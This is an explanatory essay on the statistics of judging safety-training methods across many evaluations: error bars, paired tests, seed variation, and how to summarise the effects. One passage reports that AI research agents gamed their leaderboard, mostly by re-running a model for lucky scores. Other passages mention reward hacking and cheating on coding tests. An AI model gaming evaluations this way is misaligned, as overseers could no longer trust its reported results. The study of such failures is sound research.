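# Judging whether a safety training method works from its results on many evaluations

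## One trained model, one baseline and many evaluations

Safety training is further training meant to make a language model behave better, for example to deceive its users less or to refuse requests for dangerous help. Developers usually judge a new method, the *intervention*, by training one model with it and another, the *baseline*, without it, then putting both through a set of *evaluations*. Each evaluation tests one kind of behaviour and has its own items (questions, conversations or small tasks for the model) and its own scoring rule. A set may hold a dozen evaluations or fifty. Someone then has to decide whether the method works, even though the results seldom all favour the same model, some are much noisier than others, and some concern more serious failures.

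*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a recent study from OpenAI, tests a training method with unusually many evaluations. The method is based on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A language model first wrote realistic conversations, each built around one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and one of twelve domains, such as law or medicine. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the reward depended on those criteria.

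These conversations replaced only 5% of the training mix, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. The baseline began from the same starting point and trained only on the standard data, with the same amount of computation. Equal computation matters because more training alone can change a model's scores.

On fresh conversations of the kind used in training, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, as expected. The harder test was a set of 53 evaluations that researchers had built independently of the training data, covering topics such as deception, health advice and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test). The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of the 53, and the mean gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, 30 evaluations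 showed significant gains, 3 showed significant regressions and 20 showed no significant difference.

The team also trained a model in which the 5% of training data consisted only of health conversations, and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17 of them, with a mean gain of 11.3 points and a median gain of 12.6. Fourteen gains and one regression were significant. The gains varied widely. The score rose by 3.7 points on a general misalignment evaluation and by 26.4 on a set of impossible coding problems designed to elicit cheating.

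The method may well work, but the headline figures are too coarse to establish that it does. A count of 44 out of 53 gives a gain of half a point the same weight as a gain of 26. A mean reflects the size of the gains, but it depends on which evaluations are included. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a mean gain of 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that use data from real user traffic, which implies a mean of about 11.5 on the other 37. An average can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately damaged small open models by training them on subtly harmful advice. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of behaviour, two dimensions shifted clearly while the overall score did not change.

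The error bars in the OpenAI study cover only the chance variation in which items and answers were sampled for each evaluation. The study compares one model trained with the full set of traits to one baseline. Repeating either training run with a different random seed would give a somewhat different model, and the error bars don't account for that variation. The trained model also refused more often than the baseline, so part of the gain may come from more frequent refusals rather than better judgement.

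### Effects and standard errors

The *effect* on an evaluation is the trained model's score minus the baseline's, with the sign flipped where necessary so that positive means safer. If an evaluation counts failures, a fall in the count is a positive effect.

An observed effect always includes some chance variation. Kaplan gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. Models vary in how they answer the same question, and the AI judge that usually scores the answers makes mistakes, so two measurements of an unchanged model can also differ. Nobody can tell whether the half-point increase reflects a real change in the model without knowing how large those differences are.

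The *standard error* expresses this: it is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the items of an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. If *n* independent items have scores with variance Var(*s*), the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(Var(*s*) / *n*).

When each item scores 0 or 1 and the average is *p*, the variance of the scores is about *p*(1 − *p*). If a model gets half of 164 items right, its average score therefore has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or 3.9 percentage points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many items.

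*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of random variation in that number. Prediction noise arises because the model gives different answers to the same item, and an evaluator can reduce it by averaging over many answers per item. Data noise comes from the choice of items, some of which are harder than others, so resampling answers does not remove it. Whether data noise should count depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider universe.

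For a comparison, what matters is the standard error of the difference between two scores. If the two models answered different items, their errors simply accumulate. If they answered the same items, much of the data noise cancels. Wang compares this to exams. Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's. Last year's paper may have been easier. If both sat the same paper, that explanation is gone and the ten-point gap is better evidence. The formula for such a *paired* comparison is

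SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* · SE_A · SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores from item to item. It is high when the models find the same items hard, as similar models tend to. With equal standard errors and *r* = 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference and so cuts its standard error by about 29%. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction in variance at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

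For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, Wang puts the standard error of the difference at 6 points without pairing and 4 with it. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce it to 1 or 2 points, which lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A safety evaluation with one or two hundred items, analysed without pairing, will miss most effects of a few points.

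### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

A *null hypothesis* is usually the assumption that the true effect is zero, here that the intervention makes no difference to a given evaluation. To test it, one divides the observed effect by its standard error to get *z*, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero.

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a *z* at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. With a reasonably large number of items, a *z* of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.32, a *z* of 1.96 to 0.05, and a *z* of 5 to less than one in a million. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is 0.05 or less, and they are supposed to choose this cut-off before seeing the data.

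*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of p-values and related statistics. The first is that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also give the probability of that. A p-value of 0.01 means that the data would be unusual if there were no effect, not that there is a 1% chance of no effect. It is also a mistake to take a large p-value as proof of no effect. The 3.7-point gain on general misalignment in the health-only experiment had a p-value of 0.27. Zero is still a reasonable guess for the true effect, but so are 3.7 and 7 points.

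The other assumptions also matter, including that nobody highlighted the result because its p-value was small. There are many chances to do this in a table of fifty evaluations.

A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. It contains the effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. If analysts computed many such intervals under valid assumptions, about 95% of them would contain the true effect, but this does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

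Two results from the OpenAI study show why the interval deserves as much attention as the estimate. To check that safety had not come at the expense of ability, Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and HMMT, a set of competition mathematics problems. The gains were almost identical:

| Evaluation | Effect (points) | 95% interval | Implied standard error | p-value |
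|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 | about 1.25 | 0.00016 |
| HMMT | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 | about 3.0 | 0.11 |

The first is strong evidence of a gain, but the second is compatible with anything from a small loss to a ten-point gain. A count of wins and a plain average both give them equal weight.

Miller gives an invented example in which counting wins is misleading. A model called Galleon beats another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on a mathematics evaluation, with a standard error of 0.7. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points (standard error 2.1) on a coding evaluation and by 2.7 (1.7) on a multilingual one. Dreadnought wins two of the three evaluations, but only Galleon's win is hard to explain by chance. Miller infers that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon. That inference is a little hasty, because Dreadnought's wins are each about one and a half standard errors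 from zero, and together they may be evidence of a real difference that testing each evaluation separately would miss.

### Prior and posterior

Everything so far belongs to *frequentist* statistics, where probability means how often a certain kind of data would turn up under stated assumptions. *Bayesian* statistics assigns probabilities to the possible sizes of the effect. It starts with a *prior*, the distribution of belief about the effect before seeing the result, and combines it with the data to give a *posterior*, the distribution of belief afterwards.

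The arithmetic is simple when both the prior and the error in the estimate follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the evaluation gives an estimate *y* with standard error SE, then

posterior mean = (*m*/*s*² + *y*/SE²) / (1/*s*² + 1/SE²).

This is a weighted average that gives more weight to whichever is more precise, the prior or the data. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the intervention would probably change mathematics scores by only a few points in either direction, and so chose a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The HMMT result also has a standard error of about 3, so the prior and the data get equal weight, and the posterior mean is 2.4, halfway between 0 and 4.8. The posterior probability that the effect is positive is about 87%. With the same prior, the GPQA result would move only from 4.7 to about 4.0, because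 it is more precise.

A posterior gives the probability that the intervention helped, which people wrongly try to get from a p-value. That probability depends on the prior. If the prior had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 3, treating much larger changes as plausible, the same HMMT result would give a posterior mean of 4.4 and a probability of about 94% that the intervention helped.

### The ten-evaluation table

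Published studies often report too few figures to work through a method by hand, so the table below uses invented ones. It compares one trained model with one baseline on ten evaluations. As in the OpenAI study, the standard errors cover only random variation from sampling. The other columns are calculated from the effects and standard errors using the formulas above, with no correction for the number of tests.

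| Evaluation | Effect in points (standard error) | *z* | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 (1.5) | 1.33 | −0.9 to +4.9 | 0.18 |
| 2 | +1.0 (1.0) | 1.00 | −1.0 to +3.0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | +3.0 (1.5) | 2.00 | +0.1 to +5.9 | 0.046 |
| 4 | +1.5 (1.0) | 1.50 | −0.5 to +3.5 | 0.13 |
| 5 | +0.5 (1.0) | 0.50 | −1.5 to +2.5 | 0.62 |
| 6 | +2.5 (2.0) | 1.25 | −1.4 to +6.4 | 0.21 |
| 7 | +4.0 (2.0) | 2.00 | +0.1 to +7.9 | 0.046 |
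| 8 | +26.0 (4.0) | 6.50 | +18.2 to +33.8 | below 0.0001 |
| 9 | −1.2 (0.8) | −1.50 | −2.8 to +0.4 | 0.13 |
| 10 | −9.0 (3.0) | −3.00 | −14.9 to −3.1 | 0.003 |

Eight of the ten effects are positive. How often would that happen if the intervention did nothing? Counting wins gives evaluations 5 and 8 equal weight, even though the effect on evaluation 5 is half its standard error and the effect on evaluation 8 is larger than the absolute values of the other nine combined. Should evaluation 8 dominate the summary, or is it an oddity that provides only weak evidence about the method in general?

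The first seven effects are all small and positive, and only two pass the 0.05 cut-off, both narrowly. They might all reflect one modest improvement, but the evaluations might also be so alike in their items or grader that the seven results amount to only two or three pieces of evidence. One of ten results may look bad by chance, but evaluation 10 is three standard errors below zero, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If the loss is real, it is unclear whether gains elsewhere can make up for it, and the answer may depend on whether evaluation 10 measures the most dangerous behaviour of the ten.

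It is also unclear whether a verdict based on this table would be about these two models on these ten evaluations, or about what the same training would do to another model in situations that nobody has yet written an evaluation for.

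## What the conclusion is meant to cover

A table like that one could support three claims. The narrowest is that this trained model is safer than this baseline on these ten evaluations, which may be all a company needs to know when it chooses between two finished models. A broader claim is that the trained model would also be safer on other evaluations of the same kind, including ones that nobody has written yet. The third, which researchers who propose a training method usually want to make, is that anyone who ran the method again would get a safer model.

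The observed effects are the same in each case, but the uncertainty differs. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a model *artifact*, the particular model produced by one training run, from the *procedure* that produced it. The paper is about BERT, an early language model that features in thousands of papers. Most of that work used a few publicly released copies. Its conclusions applied to those copies, but it was often unclear whether they held for BERT's training procedure in general.

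### Sources of variation

One can write the observed effect on a single evaluation as a sum:

observed effect = *M* + *E* + *R* + *G* + *I* + *A*.

*M* is what the method does on average, across repeated training runs and across evaluations of the relevant kind. The other terms are departures from that average:

- *E* (evaluation): the method helps more with some behaviours than with others. The standard deviation of *E* is the *heterogeneity*, τ.
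- *R* (training runs): this trained model may have turned out safer than the method usually makes models, or this baseline less safe than usual.
- *G* (grader): the grader may consistently favour one model's answers.
- *I* (items): this is the data noise from the choice of items.
- *A* (answers): this is the prediction noise from sampling the models' answers.

If these terms are independent, their variances add up:

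Var(observed effect) = τ² + σ_R² + σ_G² + σ_I²/*n* + σ_A²/(*nm*),

where *n* is the number of items and *m* is the number of answers each model gives per item. Adding items shrinks the item term, and the answer term with it, because every new item brings new answers. It does nothing to τ, σ_R or σ_G. With a million items in each evaluation, a team would know almost exactly how these two models compare on these ten evaluations according to this grader, and would know no more than before about another training run.

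| Source of variation | What reduces it | Must it count for "safer on these evaluations"? | For "safer on similar evaluations"? | For "the method works when run again"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | More items | Yes, unless only these exact items matter | Yes | Yes |
| Answers | More answers or more items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader | Checking against human labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations | More evaluations | No | Yes | Only if the claim extends to other evaluations |
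| Training runs | More runs of both recipes | No | No | Yes |

The best balance between the number of questions and the number of answers per question depends on the evaluation. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) split the variance of scores into a part between questions and a part within them. NIST, which published the report, gives the example of two reasoning tests, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Compared with the fallacies test, the models were more consistent on any given table question, but their performance varied more between table questions. Extra answers per question would therefore help more on the fallacies test, and extra questions would help more on the tables test.

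A grader's random mistakes average out over many items, but a consistent bias does not. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used an AI judge to label refusals. Their models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average according to the judge's labels, but an audit of those labels lowered the estimate to 28%. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes a bias that is the same size for both. But if safety training changes how a model words its refusals, the judge may miss more of them in one model than in the other.

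In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw AI-judge scores produce too many false positives. Surprisingly, for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and human raters agreed almost perfectly. Arawjo recommends having people label a subset of the answers, estimating the judge's bias from those labels, and correcting for it in the test.

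### The single-run problem

The random seed of a training run usually sets the order of the training examples and often some of the starting weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how the resulting differences between runs misled them. They were fine-tuning open models to reason in Greek and had spent weeks interpreting score differences between training sets and schedules. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed:

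| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers without the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points between the best and worst runs was larger than any measured effect of data or recipe. The usual error bar for a test of that size, about ±3.4 points, accounts only for the choice of items. The worst run also did worse on both logic and instruction-following. But some behaviour hardly depended on the seed. For example, all three models reasoned in Greek when they should have.

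This was training for a capability, not for safety, and three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but if runs follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 28 points.

The main difficulty in interpreting a table of safety evaluations is that several scores can fall together. If one training run happens to produce a more cautious model, that model will probably do better on jailbreaks, dangerous advice and harmful requests. Eight wins out of ten may therefore all result from the same chance difference between runs.

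Scores on safety evaluations can also differ by several points between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions, repeating each run with five seeds, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different scores. The main finding still held, as fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case.

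Chang and colleagues used a much larger set of 150 models, each with a billion parameters. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then ran the same safety training on each pretrained model with two different seeds. Each of the 150 models answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%. Estimating a dataset's average failure rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time.

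A study of safety training usually starts both models from the same pretrained model, so much of the random variation from pretraining cancels out. Going by the shares above, the seed for later training alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 2 points per model, or 3 points for the difference between two models. In this experiment the seed changed only the order of the examples. Results may well vary more with reinforcement learning, where a model's own answers feed back into its training.

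If we borrow 3 points as the standard deviation of *R*, the *z* values in the ten-evaluation table move closer to zero. Evaluation 3 has an effect of +3.0 and a standard error of 1.5. When that effect is used as evidence about the method, its standard error becomes √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.4, and *z* falls from 2.0 to 0.9. For evaluation 10, *z* goes from −3.0 to −2.1, and for evaluation 8 from 6.5 to 5.2.

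Luck in training can have worse consequences for the mean. The ten effects average 3.0 points, with a standard error of 0.64 if we count only sampling error and assume it is independent across evaluations. If luck in training affected each evaluation separately, the standard error would be 1.1. If it shifted all ten by the same amount, the standard error would be 3.1, about as large as the mean itself. Adding evaluations would hardly reduce this error, because they would all share the shift. A shared shift of two points could also explain the first seven results in the table, since subtracting 2 from each leaves none more than 1.5 standard errors from zero.

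Neither the paper by Jagadeesh and colleagues nor its appendix gives the number of runs per recipe or mentions training seeds. Strictly, then, their intervals support claims only about the models they trained, not about what the recipe would produce if it were run again.

Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole result. Many of the gains are far larger than 3 points, and separate models trained on health conversations only, or on everything except health and science, also improved outside their training domains. A baseline that was unusually bad by chance could have made all of these models look better, but another experiment provides some evidence against that. The team trained a model on the same conversations with a reward for generic helpfulness, and it did not significantly beat the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.75). If the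 baseline had been unusually bad, this model should have looked good too. However, this is only one extra run, so it can't show how much the results would vary over many.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

A more direct check is to train the baseline twice with different seeds and run both models on all the evaluations. The analyst treats one of them as if it had been trained with the safety method, then calculates the effects, the wins and the mean as in the real comparison. Neither model received the intervention, so any differences come from chance in training and testing. If one baseline beats the other on eight evaluations out of ten, then eight wins for the intervention could also be due to chance.

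A single pair of baselines might be unusually similar or unusually different, so more runs are better. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and there are *k* runs of each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*k*) from training alone. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 0.05 level:

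*k* ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)².

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the study would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than its budget allowed.

Repeating only the baseline also assumes that the intervention leaves the spread between runs unchanged. *No Safe Dose* (2026) gives a counterexample from image generation. It compares generators trained on data with 1.21% unsafe images to generators trained on data with none, using five training runs of each and five measurements per model. The standard deviation of the rate of unsafe output was 0.65 points with the unsafe images in the data and 2.68 points without them. The training seed explained 6% of the variance in the first case and 55% in the second. Repeating only the runs on the unsafe data would have greatly understated the noise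 in the comparison.

The paper gives 95% intervals of 21.5% to 22.1% for the models trained with unsafe images and 16.7% to 18.8% for those trained without. Judging by its width, the second interval was calculated as if its 25 measurements were independent, but they come from only five models. Allowing for that widens it to roughly 15% to 20.5%. The two intervals still don't overlap, so the conclusion holds, though it might not have if the difference had been smaller.

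The sounder design runs both recipes several times. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports three runs each of a safety method and its baseline on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The method aims to reduce a measure of template sensitivity, which was 23.80 ± 2.36 for the baseline and 11.92 ± 1.04 for the method. The gap is about five times the larger spread, so luck is an implausible explanation even with only three runs of each.

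Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. *DACE* (2026) compares two safety-training methods, also with three seeds each. On one adversarial test the methods differ by 2.35 points, and their standard deviations between runs are 0.75 and 0.17. *DACE* attributes the methods' differences in instruction-following and in compliance with harmless requests to seed noise. It repeats the runs on only one of its three models, and its main results come from single runs.

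The usual obstacle to retraining from several seeds is cost. *SHARD* (2026), another safety-training paper, says that doing this for every model was not feasible. For two of their seven models, the researchers instead kept the trained model fixed and sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts. This measures *A* in the sum above but not *R*, and the paper acknowledges that it is no substitute for retraining.

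Repeated runs are useful only if all of them count toward the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent safety-training methods and score them on evaluations. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had re-run the same model to get a higher score from noise. One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard. By contrast, when the researchers tested methods proposed by people, they trained each with three seeds. They called their single-run comparisons of the agents' setup only suggestive.

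The choice of items still matters when there are many runs, because every run is tested on the same items. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times and measured how strongly each copy linked occupations to gender. Their bias score, a correlation, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the pretraining runs. They then trained each copy further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The score fell by an average of 0.162 (p = 0.001) when they compared each copy with its own earlier version. This reduction would have been much harder to see by comparing unrelated copies.

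They also tested whether using the altered text from the very start of training reduced bias further. This time there was no earlier version of each copy to compare with. The extra reduction was 0.064. They repeatedly resampled the runs and test items with replacement and counted how often the difference changed sign. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the items, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so resampling only one would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

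How much of the training one repeats also matters. Chang and colleagues measured whether pairs of models failed on the same jailbreak prompts. After correction for sampling noise, the correlation was 0.984 for two models built on the same pretraining run and 0.811 for two built on different runs with the same data. Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed raised the correlation only to 0.844, because small differences in computation still led to a different model. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs when only the seed for later training changed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

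If a team repeats only the safety training, it learns what the method does to one pretrained model. This is enough to decide whether to use the method on that model. A developer who wants to use the method on next year's model needs evidence from several pretrained models.

### Evaluations as a fixed set or a sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a related mistake in research on language. Suppose experimenters test whether people read nouns faster than verbs by giving many participants a few dozen of each. If the nouns happen to be easy ones, almost everyone will read them faster, and adding participants will only make the result look more certain. A significance test that accounts for variation between participants but not between words can therefore be badly misleading. Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Treating the words as *fixed* limits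 the conclusion to those words. To draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, Clark argued, researchers should treat the words as a *random* sample and account for the variation between them.

In a safety study, the evaluations correspond to the words and the items to the participants. Adding a thousand items to each evaluation would give a more precise answer about the same ten evaluations.

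Clark's critics, including Edward Wike and James Church in 1976, objected that experimenters seldom draw their test words at random, and that it can then be right to analyse those words as a fixed set. The objection is at least as strong for safety evaluations, because no list of all possible deception evaluations exists to draw from. Researchers pick evaluations that are available, affordable and relevant, and that current models don't already pass. Jagadeesh and colleagues call their set of 53 "large and broad but necessarily incomplete".

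Sometimes the conclusion only needs to cover the fixed set of evaluations. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. The aim is to know those questions, so their selection adds no uncertainty. Similarly, a company might choose ten evaluations because its safety policy names ten failures. It doesn't need to generalize to other failures, although the items within each evaluation will usually still represent many similar situations.

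Someone who wants to generalise further has to say what the evaluations represent. Random-effects estimates and prediction intervals treat them as a sample from a wider population, which is a reasonable approximation when there is no prior reason to expect larger effects on some evaluations than on others. The approximation is least convincing when the evaluations fall into obvious groups. In the OpenAI study, the mean gain of 9.1 points applies to a set in which 30% of the evaluations use real user traffic, where the gains were much smaller. For a population in which 80% did, the mean would be about 5.2.

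Holding back some evaluations gives more direct evidence and does not require a random sample. Chen and colleagues let their agents improve a model's scores on three to five evaluations of each failure, such as sycophancy or deception, and kept another evaluation hidden from them. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden evaluation. When the agents worked on only one evaluation, the gains did not generalise. The results on the hidden evaluations are good evidence that the highest-scoring methods did more than exploit the quirks of particular tests, though the researchers also chose the hidden evaluations.

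*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three requirements for inferring a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. The test must be large enough, its inputs must resemble those the model will meet in use, and good behaviour must extend beyond the items tested. Adding items helps only with the first requirement. For a developer whose main concern is ordinary users, the 16 evaluations based on real traffic are therefore probably better evidence than the other 37, even though they are fewer and show a smaller gain.

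## Mean, median and other summaries of the effects

Once a team has decided which evaluations its conclusion covers, it has to summarize the effects in a form readers can act on. This means choosing a scale for the effects and a rule for combining them. Either choice can change whether the method appears to work, even on the same data.

### A common scale

Evaluations report scores in different units. One may give the percentage of jailbreak prompts that a model refuses, another an average grade from 1 to 10. Even two percentages can be hard to compare. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on health conversations only, its score on impossible coding problems rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score on a set of alignment questions rose from 0.940 to 0.983. The coding score rose six times as much, but it was still far from the maximum, while the alignment score had almost reached it.

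The simplest scale is the raw difference in points. A *standardised effect* divides that difference by the standard deviation of the item scores, so that evaluations with different units become comparable. A third option is the share of the remaining gap that training closes. Chen and colleagues, who had AI agents invent safety-training methods, call this the *closed fraction*:

closed fraction = (trained score − baseline score) / (best possible score − baseline score).

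It is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for no change and negative if the score got worse. If every item is pass or fail, it equals the proportion of failures that training removed. The table shows the two OpenAI results on all three scales, assuming pass-or-fail items for the standardised effects.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained | Raw effect | Standardised effect | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
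| Impossible coding problems | 0.136 | 0.400 | 26.4 points | 0.62 | 31% |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 4.3 points | 0.22 | 72% |

Suppose method A produced only the coding gain and method B produced only the gain on alignment questions. Averaged over the two evaluations, A's gain is larger in points (13.2 against 2.2) and in standardised units (0.31 against 0.11), but B closes a larger fraction of the gap (36% against 15%).

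Raw points are the right scale for counting how many failures a method prevents in situations like those in the test. But safety evaluations often provoke failures much more often than ordinary use does. A model that cheats on most deliberately impossible problems may cheat on very few of the problems that programmers give it. If it fails 1% of the time in ordinary use, training can't lower that rate by 26 points, but it could lower it by 31% of its present value. The closed fraction may therefore carry over better to ordinary use. This assumes that training removes about the same proportion of failures in both settings, which could easily be wrong.

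Closed fractions become unreliable when the baseline is close to the maximum, because a small error in the score is then a large share of the gap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the same paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner limited the problem by using an evaluation only if the baseline scored below 0.9, which would have ruled out the alignment questions above. They also required a score above 0.05, since a score near zero may mean that a model lacks some ability rather than that it misbehaves. Their evaluations had about 200 items on average. With 200 pass-or-fail items, a score of 0.9 has a standard error of 2.1 points, which is still a fifth of the gap. The scale is also lopsided, because a gain can't exceed 100% but a fall of 20 points from 0.9 counts as −200%.

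Standardised effects depend on the mix of items. If the graded answers to an evaluation all receive similar scores, their standard deviation is small and even a slight change looks large. A standardised effect is also easy to confuse with *z*, which divides by the standard error rather than the standard deviation. The standard error shrinks as items are added, so an average of *z* values would give more weight to long evaluations.

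With results from many models, an analyst can estimate how hard each evaluation is. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) does this with ideas from item response theory, which is used in educational testing. It uses a curve for each evaluation to convert scores to a common scale, adjusting for differences in difficulty and for scores that bunch up near the maximum. Two models are far too few to estimate these curves. A single scale is also easier to defend for several mathematics tests than for a mixture of tests on deception, jailbreaks and health advice.

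### Mean against median

On the ten-evaluation table, the usual summaries disagree considerably even if we keep to raw points:

| Summary | Calculation | Result (points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the effects and divide by ten | 3.03 | What is the average change, if a point counts the same everywhere? |
| Median | Take the midpoint of the two middle effects | 1.75 | What change do half of the evaluations exceed? |
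| 10% trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, then average the rest | 1.66 | What is the average change apart from the extremes? |
| Geometric mean | Multiply *n* positive numbers and take the *n*th root | Not usable, as two effects are negative | What is the typical size of quantities that combine by multiplication? |
| Minimum | Take the lowest effect | −9.0 | How bad is the worst result? |

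The mean is a poor guide to the typical evaluation here, because eight of the ten effects are below it. Dropping evaluation 8 would lower it to 0.48, and dropping evaluation 10 would raise it to 4.37. Dropping any other evaluation leaves it between 2.9 and 3.5. Sampling noise can't explain the effect on evaluation 8. The method may have had a large effect on one behaviour, or the training data may have happened to resemble that test. Either way, "the method improves safety by three points" would be misleading about the other nine evaluations.

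The median avoids this problem. If the effect on evaluation 8 had been zero, the mean would have fallen from 3.03 to 0.43, but the median only from 1.75 to 1.25. *FLARE* (2026) provides some evidence for the median from another field. It ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, by combining many scores for each model. The median gave the best rank correlation on 9 of 11 datasets, averaging 0.70 against 0.52 for the mean, because a few abnormal scores distorted the mean. The median was barely ahead on ordinary correlation, which uses the values rather than the ranks, at 0.56 against 0.54.

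In a safety study, an extreme score may be the most important result, but the median can hide it. If evaluation 10 had fallen by 90 points instead of 9, the median would still be 1.75. It would also be 1.75 if each of the four lowest effects were −50. Because the median can be the same for a modest improvement and for severe declines on four evaluations out of ten, it should not be the only basis for a decision about safety.

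Arawjo chose means over medians in designing statistical software for AI evaluation, partly because means are more common and partly because they "capture tailed behavior that medians mask". Arawjo is writing about items within an evaluation, where this masking is even easier to see. If a model answers 95 of 100 prompts perfectly and gives dangerous help on the other five, its median score is perfect.

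A severe loss on one evaluation lowers the mean, but large gains on others can outweigh it. If the other nine effects stayed the same, the score on evaluation 10 would have to fall by more than 39 points before the mean in the table became negative. A reader who saw only the mean of 3.03 would have no reason to suspect any loss.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues compared ways to summarize an algorithm's scores across many video games. They pointed out that a few games can dominate the mean, while an algorithm can score zero on nearly half of the games without affecting the median. They recommended the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the scores, pooled over games and training runs. It uses more of the data than the median and still resists outliers. For the ten effects here, it is also 1.75.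 But it discards the lowest quarter of the results, where a dangerous regression would be.

The minimum is useful when an attacker can choose the weakest point. If a model resists two kinds of jailbreak but not a third, attackers will use the third. In such cases, though, the relevant minimum is the trained model's lowest final score, not its smallest improvement. The minimum is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose the true effect were +2 on each of ten evaluations, with independent errors and a standard error of 1.5. The lowest observed effect would be about −0.3 on average, and with fifty evaluations it would be about −1.4. The worst result would usually look like a regression even though the method had helped on every evaluation.

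Comparing the mean and median is a quick way to check whether a few large gains account for the average. In the health-only experiment, the median gain of 12.6 points was higher than the mean of 11.3. At least ten of the 19 evaluations improved by 12.6 points or more, so the large gain on impossible coding problems does not account for the average. Jagadeesh and colleagues report only the mean for the full set of 53 evaluations, so readers can't make the same comparison there.

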